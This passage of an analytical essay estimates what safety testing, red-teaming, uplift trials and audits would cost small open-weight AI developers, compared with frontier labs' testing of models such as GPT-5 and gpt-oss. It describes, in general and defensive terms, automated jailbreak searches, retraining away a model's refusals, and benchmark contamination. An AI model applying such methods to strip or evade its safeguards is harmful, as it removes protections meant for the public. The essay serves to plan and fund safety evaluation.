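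Attention probably mattered more to Arcee than a month's sales. Investors were turning the company down, and its best argument for investment was a model that thousands of developers were using. A delay also gives competitors time to release something better. Google released its open-weight Gemma 4 in the same week as Trinity-Large-Thinking. In VentureBeat's comparison, Gemma scored 84.3 percent on a set of difficult science questions and Trinity scored 76.3 percent.

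So Arcee could have afforded the testing, and probably a month's delay as well, at a likely cost of $100,000 to $500,000 in cash, or 1 to 6 percent of what it had left. It is harder to say how much losing its place in the news would have hurt the company, and a founder who had just bet the company on one model would have been reluctant to take that risk.

### Building on another company's model

Arcee had to do all the testing of Trinity Large itself, because nobody had tested it before. Prime Intellect and Nous started from models that were already public, and companies in their position may be able to rely on the original developer's tests.

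A startup that adapts gpt-oss-120b for customer service can reasonably skip most of the biology tests. OpenAI's engineers could not raise that model to the "High" level in biology, and a startup that trains it on customers' complaints is unlikely to do so by accident. The argument is weaker if the startup trains the model on scientific papers, uses far more computing than OpenAI did, or gives the model new tools.

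Tests of refusals don't carry over in the same way, because even ordinary training can make a model's answers less safe, as happened with Olmo 3. An adapted model therefore needs its own safeguard tests, even if the new training had nothing to do with safety.

Capabilities can change a great deal too. Trinity-Large-Preview scored 24 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Trinity-Large-Thinking scored 96.3 percent a few months later. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* describes the second model as the same base with further training in reasoning and tool use. Anyone still relying on the Preview's test results in April would have badly underestimated the new model's ability in mathematics, and could have underestimated its hacking ability just as badly. Training of this kind deserves a new capability evaluation, whether the base model is the developer's own or another company's.

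The simplest approach is to run the same tests on the model before and after adapting it. The original weights are already public, so the startup's release adds only what the adaptation changed. With 1,000 H100 hours, 40 hours of a biologist's time and two engineers for two weeks, the comparison would cost $16,000 to $22,000. A careful startup would also retrain both versions for misuse before comparing them, which would raise the cost.

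A startup that builds on another developer's model can reuse only the safety results that developer published. Trinity Large's technical report contains none, so each company that builds on the model would have to evaluate the base model itself or go without. If ten companies each spent $73,000 on the same tests, they would spend $730,000 in total, at least seven times what Arcee would have spent to run the tests once and publish the results.

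## The costs and the budgets compared

The tests that Arcee could have run on Trinity Large would have cost $73,000, less than half a percent of the $20 million it spent on its models. The same $73,000 is more than 120 times what it cost to make Alpaca. Whether a small developer can afford testing therefore depends heavily on the developer and the test.

The table compares four testing efforts with four model budgets. For Pythia, BLOOM and Olmo 3 Think, the budget is what the training GPUs would cost to rent at late-2026 prices. Arcee's $20 million also paid for salaries, data and its smaller models.

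| Testing effort | Grade of evidence | Pythia ($0.8–1.5 million) | BLOOM ($1.6–3.0 million) | Olmo 3 Think ($3.8–8.3 million) | Arcee ($20 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5's outside experts, $250,000–$750,000 | Priced quantity | 16–92% | 8–46% | 3–20% | 1.3–3.8% |
| GPT-5.6's automated search, $640,000–$1.96 million | Priced quantity | 129% | 65% | 17% | 3–10% |
| Active Site trial, $1.9 million | Published cost | 125–233% | 63–117% | 23–50% | 9.5% |
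| One-week specialist engagement, $8,000–$24,000 | Published hours, assumed price | 0.5–2.9% | 0.3–1.5% | 0.1–0.6% | 0.04–0.12% |

Most of the ranges are wide because one end pairs the cheapest testing with the most expensive GPUs, and the other pairs the most expensive testing with the cheapest GPUs. For GPT-5.6's search, the first three columns divide GPU hours by GPU hours, so the rental price doesn't affect them. The shares for the three research models are somewhat too high because their budgets leave out salaries.

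Only the Active Site trial and Arcee's budget have dollar totals from people who knew the actual spending. If the salaries of Active Site's team came on top of the $1.9 million, the trial cost about $2.5 million, or 12.5 percent of Arcee's budget. Olmo 3's budget depends on the GPU price. If it was the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues give, the trial's $1.9 million, without the added salaries, would be 69 percent of it.

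The ratios are much worse for the cheapest models. *Puro-2B*, a small laboratory's model from 2026, cost less than $5,090 to train, according to the title of its paper. One week of specialist testing would cost 1.6 to 4.7 times as much.

### GPU hours against GPU hours

GPT-5.6's search took 700,000 A100-equivalent hours and BLOOM was trained on A100s, so comparing the two requires no assumptions about prices and few about chips. The 384 GPUs that trained BLOOM would have taken 76 days to run the search. Le Scao and colleagues report that the whole training run took about three and a half months.

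The other comparisons are rougher. They assume that an H100 or GH200 does the work of three A100s, and a B300 the work of six.

| Model | GPU hours for training | GPT-5.6's search as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, all training runs | 544,280 (A100) | 129% |
| BLOOM, final run | 1,082,990 (A100) | 65% |
| Lucie 7B | 574,564 (H100) | 41% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 1.38 million (H100) | 17% |
| Trinity Large | 1.62 million (B300) | 7% |
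| Apertus, larger model | 6 million (GH200) | 4% |

The search also took almost ten times the 72,300 hours that Biderman and colleagues report for training the largest Pythia model once.

Lucie 7B is an open-source model trained on Jean Zay, the French supercomputer that BigScience used. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), the machine's newer section supplies up to 12.75 million H100 hours a year. A search the size of OpenAI's would take 1.8 percent of that. A national computing center could grant this, but the Lucie team would have had to request two fifths more time than it used for training.

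Newer clusters could finish the search faster. Ai2's 1,024 H100s could do it in nine and a half days, and Arcee's 2,048 B300s in about two and a half.

A small developer would also need fewer GPU hours for the same number of attempts, because each attempt means running the model, and a smaller model takes less computation to run. OpenAI doesn't disclose how large GPT-5.6 Sol is. If it does ten times as much arithmetic per token as a small developer's model, and the attacking models can shrink in proportion, the equivalent search would take 70,000 A100 hours and cost $105,000 to $196,000. That would still be more than most small developers could justify spending on jailbreaks, given that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

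### What audits would cost

An audit costs far more than a week of red-teaming because the auditor examines the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "assurance levels" based on how much an audit's conclusions can be trusted. Its cost figures, given "with very high uncertainty", are outsiders' estimates rather than price quotes from auditors.

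| Level | What the auditors rely on | Estimated cost | Share of Arcee's $20 million | Share of a $2 million budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Typically a few weeks of tests, plus the company's own statements | $300,000–$600,000 | 1.5–3% | 15–30% |
| 2 | Months of gathering direct evidence, including checks that the tested model is the deployed one | About $1 million or more | 5% or more | 50% or more |
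| 3 and 4 | Continuous access and specialized technical checks | Several million dollars a year | 15% or more a year, if "several" means at least three | More than the whole budget |

Money isn't yet the main obstacle to the deepest audits. Brundage and colleagues consider Level 3 very difficult today and Level 4 infeasible.

A Level 1 audit would be a questionable purchase for an open-weight developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it cannot detect capabilities that take sophisticated effort to bring out, and those matter most when anyone can retrain the model. The modest version of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests addresses that problem for $60,000 to $76,000. The audit would also cover the theft of model weights, a risk that mostly disappears once the developer publishes them. The audit could still be worth the money to a startup that needs to reassure large customers.

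### What cybersecurity tests cost

Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that building it responsibly would mean buying such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price.

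At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. It would also become less useful over time, because its flaws would stop being secret as software makers found and fixed them. One frontier company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. A small developer could give that answer only if its model was already dangerously good at hacking.

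Tests with artificial flaws are far cheaper. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write software projects with planted vulnerabilities, then tested whether other models could find and repair them. Each project cost about $0.64 to generate, or $226 for all 353. The researchers budgeted about $5,000 in fees to evaluate nine models, each run in two different agent programs. Evaluating one model would cost about $560, or 79 cents per attempt.

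*ORBIT* (2026), which tests groups of AI agents for safety and security, reports nearly the same cost. A typical run of 50 coding tasks cost $40.76, or 82 cents per task. The whole study cost $7,974, including runs left out of the paper, and needed no GPUs because the models ran on other companies' servers. Neither figure includes the researchers' time.

These tests are cheap partly because they measure something simpler. The best model in *SecProbe* fully repaired 28 percent of the projects, which indicates how well it understands vulnerable code but not whether it could break into a defended network. A passing score can also mislead, since an expert who examined 100 repairs that had passed the automatic tests found eight of them incomplete.

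### Can small developers run comparable tests?

Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI concede that organizations with less money may not be able to use outside red-teaming at scale. Canal has a similar problem, although his company tests models and doesn't build them.

The table supports this view for research groups. Repeating the Active Site trial would cost more than all of Pythia's training, and a collective whose support comes as GPU time couldn't pay for it regardless of how the two costs compare. Some tests also require things a small developer can't buy, such as past user conversations, which a developer that has never hosted a model doesn't have. To test GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and graded the results. From these, it predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy.

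But a developer can learn a good deal without matching OpenAI's spending, because the first hours of testing find the most. The biologists who tested GPT-5 needed an average of 127 hours for each serious finding. If such findings arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of making at least one in *h* hours is

*P = 1 − e^(−h/127)*

An 80-hour engagement would have a 47 percent chance of a serious finding, and the biologists' full 380 hours would have a 95 percent chance. Extending the work to 5,000 hours would add only five percentage points, though testers would find many more separate flaws. The rate comes from three events and one well-defended model, so the percentages are only illustrative. Testers would probably find flaws faster in a model with weaker refusals.

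This reply is weaker for open weights, because a rare flaw that testers miss stays in every copy. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months, and an 80-hour engagement would have missed those. A small developer can therefore afford to look for common flaws, but needs another reason to believe that rare ones would do little harm. The usual reason is that the model is too weak, or too similar to models already available, to add much danger.

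### Are frontier totals the right yardstick?

A different view is that the frontier laboratories' totals are the wrong comparison. Two groups of researchers supply the premises for this view, though neither makes the argument about budgets itself.

Much frontier testing concerns safeguards that open weights don't have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Stephen Casper of MIT and 21 co-authors, calls external filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. GPT-5.6's automated search largely tested such filters, as did some of the work on GPT-5. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connections to other services and reported 47 problems, of which OpenAI considered ten notable. They were testing the whole product, and a downloaded model doesn't include those connections.

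The other premise is that scrutiny should increase with capability. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 audits for "frontier" systems, which they define as no more than a year behind the best, and Level 2 audits only for the most advanced companies. One engineer estimates that Apertus is about two years behind, so it would not need either audit under these recommendations.

If both premises hold, OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are a better comparison than its tests of GPT-5.6. The staff and biologists for the gpt-oss tests cost an estimated $224,000 to $462,000, excluding GPUs. That is 1.1 to 2.3 percent of Arcee's $20 million, 3 to 12 percent of Olmo 3's training cost, and 11 to 23 percent of a $2 million budget. The estimate is based on guessed hours, so it is much weaker evidence than the GPU counts.

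There are two good replies. The first is that Casper and his co-authors also call for tests of models that people have modified, so a developer that drops filter testing from its budget should add those tests.

The second reply is that some open-weight models are no longer far behind. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with many others, argues that developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all.

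Small developers can get such a model cheaply by adapting an existing one. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on an earlier GLM model, and another startup could do the same with GLM-5.2. If it spent $100,000 on the adaptation, its model would still count as frontier by Brundage and colleagues' definition, and a Level 1 audit would cost three to six times as much as the adaptation. Testing only what its own training changed would be cheaper, but the startup would then depend on earlier tests of GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai published no safety framework.

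A developer's budget is a poor guide to how much testing its model needs. The argument that less capable models need less testing holds for Apertus and Pythia, but not for a startup with a small budget that builds on someone else's frontier model.

### Sharing the fixed costs

In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti argues that a lack of talent is a bigger obstacle to running more uplift trials than a lack of money, and that AI companies could pool their contributions. If 20 developers split the cost of a trial like Active Site's equally, each would pay $95,000, or 4.75 percent of a $2 million budget. A $400,000 virology benchmark would cost each developer $20,000. Data filters cost even less to share, because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues have already published the code for theirs.

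Other sources agree with Righetti that skilled people are scarce. Brundage and colleagues list finding enough competent auditors among the most urgent problems for their proposal. They also expect automation and shared infrastructure to make audits cheaper, but warn that auditors may spend the savings on more computing.

Someone still has to fund the work upfront. No small developer helped fund the Active Site trial, and each has an incentive to wait for others to pay because it can read the published results free. Twenty volunteer collectives and startups would struggle even to agree on a schedule.

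Public tests also become less useful over time. Amin Karbasi, a vice president at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Cisco built an internal benchmark for its own open models because it had nothing better. *SecProbe* partly addresses the problem with agents that can write new tasks for less than a dollar each. They can't do this for biology, where checking whether a protocol works requires a laboratory.

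Casper and his co-authors point out that filters worked in some experiments but not when OpenAI applied one to gpt-oss, and that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run. Developers can download a shared filter for free, but they still have to pay to check that it worked, and training the model again could cost as much as training it the first time.

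Timing is the main difficulty with sharing trials. Righetti's twice-yearly trials could come too late for a developer that had already published its weights. In a footnote, he suggests a continuous trial that would keep recruiting people as new models appear. This could spare a small developer the wait for the next trial to begin, but participants would still need weeks in the laboratory.

A developer can gain some time by releasing in stages, one of the strategies Casper and his co-authors want researchers to study. The developer would host the model itself for a few weeks, watch how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. Running eight H100s around the clock for 30 days would cost $16,000 to $35,000, which most startups can afford. Hosting the model first would let the developer correct common flaws while it still can, but would reveal little about what people could do by retraining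 the model.

Righetti is probably right about large companies, but small developers lack specialists partly because they can't afford to pay them. Sharing tests would reduce the cost of designing them, but each developer would still have to run them on its own model, interpret the results and fix the flaws.

### Three plans for a $2 million model

A hypothetical startup has $2 million in cash to spend on one open-weight model, including salaries and GPUs. The model uses about as many parameters per token as gpt-oss-120b, and the startup pays its engineers $150,000 a year. It is considering three levels of spending on tests.

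| Share of budget | Amount | What it buys | What remains out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $20,000 | A comparison with public models, a version that doesn't refuse, some help from a biologist, and up to about 100 hours of red-teaming | Retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible |
| 5% | $100,000 | A modest version of the gpt-oss tests and a one-week specialist engagement | A basic audit, or a month in which the team waits |
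| 25% | $500,000 | The 5% plan, 1,000 expert hours, a desk-based uplift study and a month's wait; or the 5% plan and an inexpensive audit | A laboratory trial, or a search the size of GPT-5.6's |

A **one percent** budget covers two weeks of an engineer's work on the tests, which costs $5,800. Making a version of the model that doesn't refuse takes 100 H100 hours, and comparing the models takes another 1,000. Together, those hours cost $3,000 to $6,600. Forty hours of a biologist's time cost $2,000 to $4,400. The remaining $3,200 to $9,200 would buy 36 to 102 hours of red-teaming at the median rate of $90 an hour. If the red-teamers made serious findings as often per hour as the GPT-5 biologists did, they would have a 25 to 55 percent chance of making one in that time.

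At this level, the startup has to compare GPU prices carefully. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI tools for scientific research, reports September prices of $350 to $1,940 a month for an H100 running only during business hours, or $2 to $11 an hour. At the highest price, the 1,100 hours alone would use more than half of the $20,000.

This plan may be enough for a model clearly weaker than several that people can already download. In that case, the plan mostly documents that the model is weaker. But if the comparison shows that the model is stronger than expected in biology or hacking, the startup has no money left to find out how much stronger.

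A five percent budget would cover both the gpt-oss tests, at $60,000 to $76,000, and the specialist engagement, at $8,000 to $24,000, for a total of $68,000 to $100,000. If prices are at the low end, up to $32,000 would remain. The startup could spend $18,000 of that on three outside reviewers for a week each, similar in scale to the outside review OpenAI used for gpt-oss, or put the money toward filtering its training data.

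This plan buys the most relevant evidence for the money, because it tests what an attacker could do with the weights, but its budget has little room for error. A dense model such as Olmo 3 Think, which uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, would need about six times as much computing for the tests, which would cost $53,000 to $117,000 instead of $8,500 to $18,600. The plan also has no money for delay, so the startup would have to test earlier versions during training and keep the final round short.

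Red-teaming the second model would cost less. If the same engineers reuse their software, the tests and another specialist engagement would cost $33,000 to $65,000, or 1.6 to 3.3 percent of the budget.

The **25 percent plan** adds a thousand expert hours, a fifth of the outside testing of GPT-5, to the 5 percent plan. At $50 to $150 an hour, these would cost $50,000 to $150,000. A desk-based uplift study would cost $64,000 in pay for 100 participants, each working 16 hours at $40 an hour. Three staff members working only on testing during a 20-day window would add $35,000 in salaries. The total, including the 5 percent plan, is $217,000 to $349,000.

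The startup should keep much of the remaining $151,000 to $283,000 for repairs and new tests, since finding flaws is of little use without the means to fix them. It could also enlarge the uplift study, because OpenAI's study with 100 people was inconclusive. With $151,000 it could pay 236 more participants, though someone would also have to grade their answers. Buying one or two secret software flaws would be a poor use of the money, because two flaws make a very small test.

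The startup could instead combine the 5 percent plan with a Level 1 audit, if the auditor charges no more than about $400,000. The expert hours and the uplift study would probably reveal more about the model, and the audit more about the company.

Spending a quarter of the budget on tests means training a weaker model. At late-2026 prices, $500,000 would rent 83,000 to 182,000 H100 hours, which is 39 to 84 percent of what Olmo Hybrid's training run probably took. A startup that depends on impressing investors would be reluctant to give up that much compute, and a weaker model would also need less testing.

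All three plans assume that the $2 million is cash. If nine tenths of it were donated GPU time, the developer would have $200,000 in cash to spend on everything else. The 1 percent plan would still be easy to pay for, the 5 percent plan would take up to half of the cash, and the 25 percent plan would be impossible.
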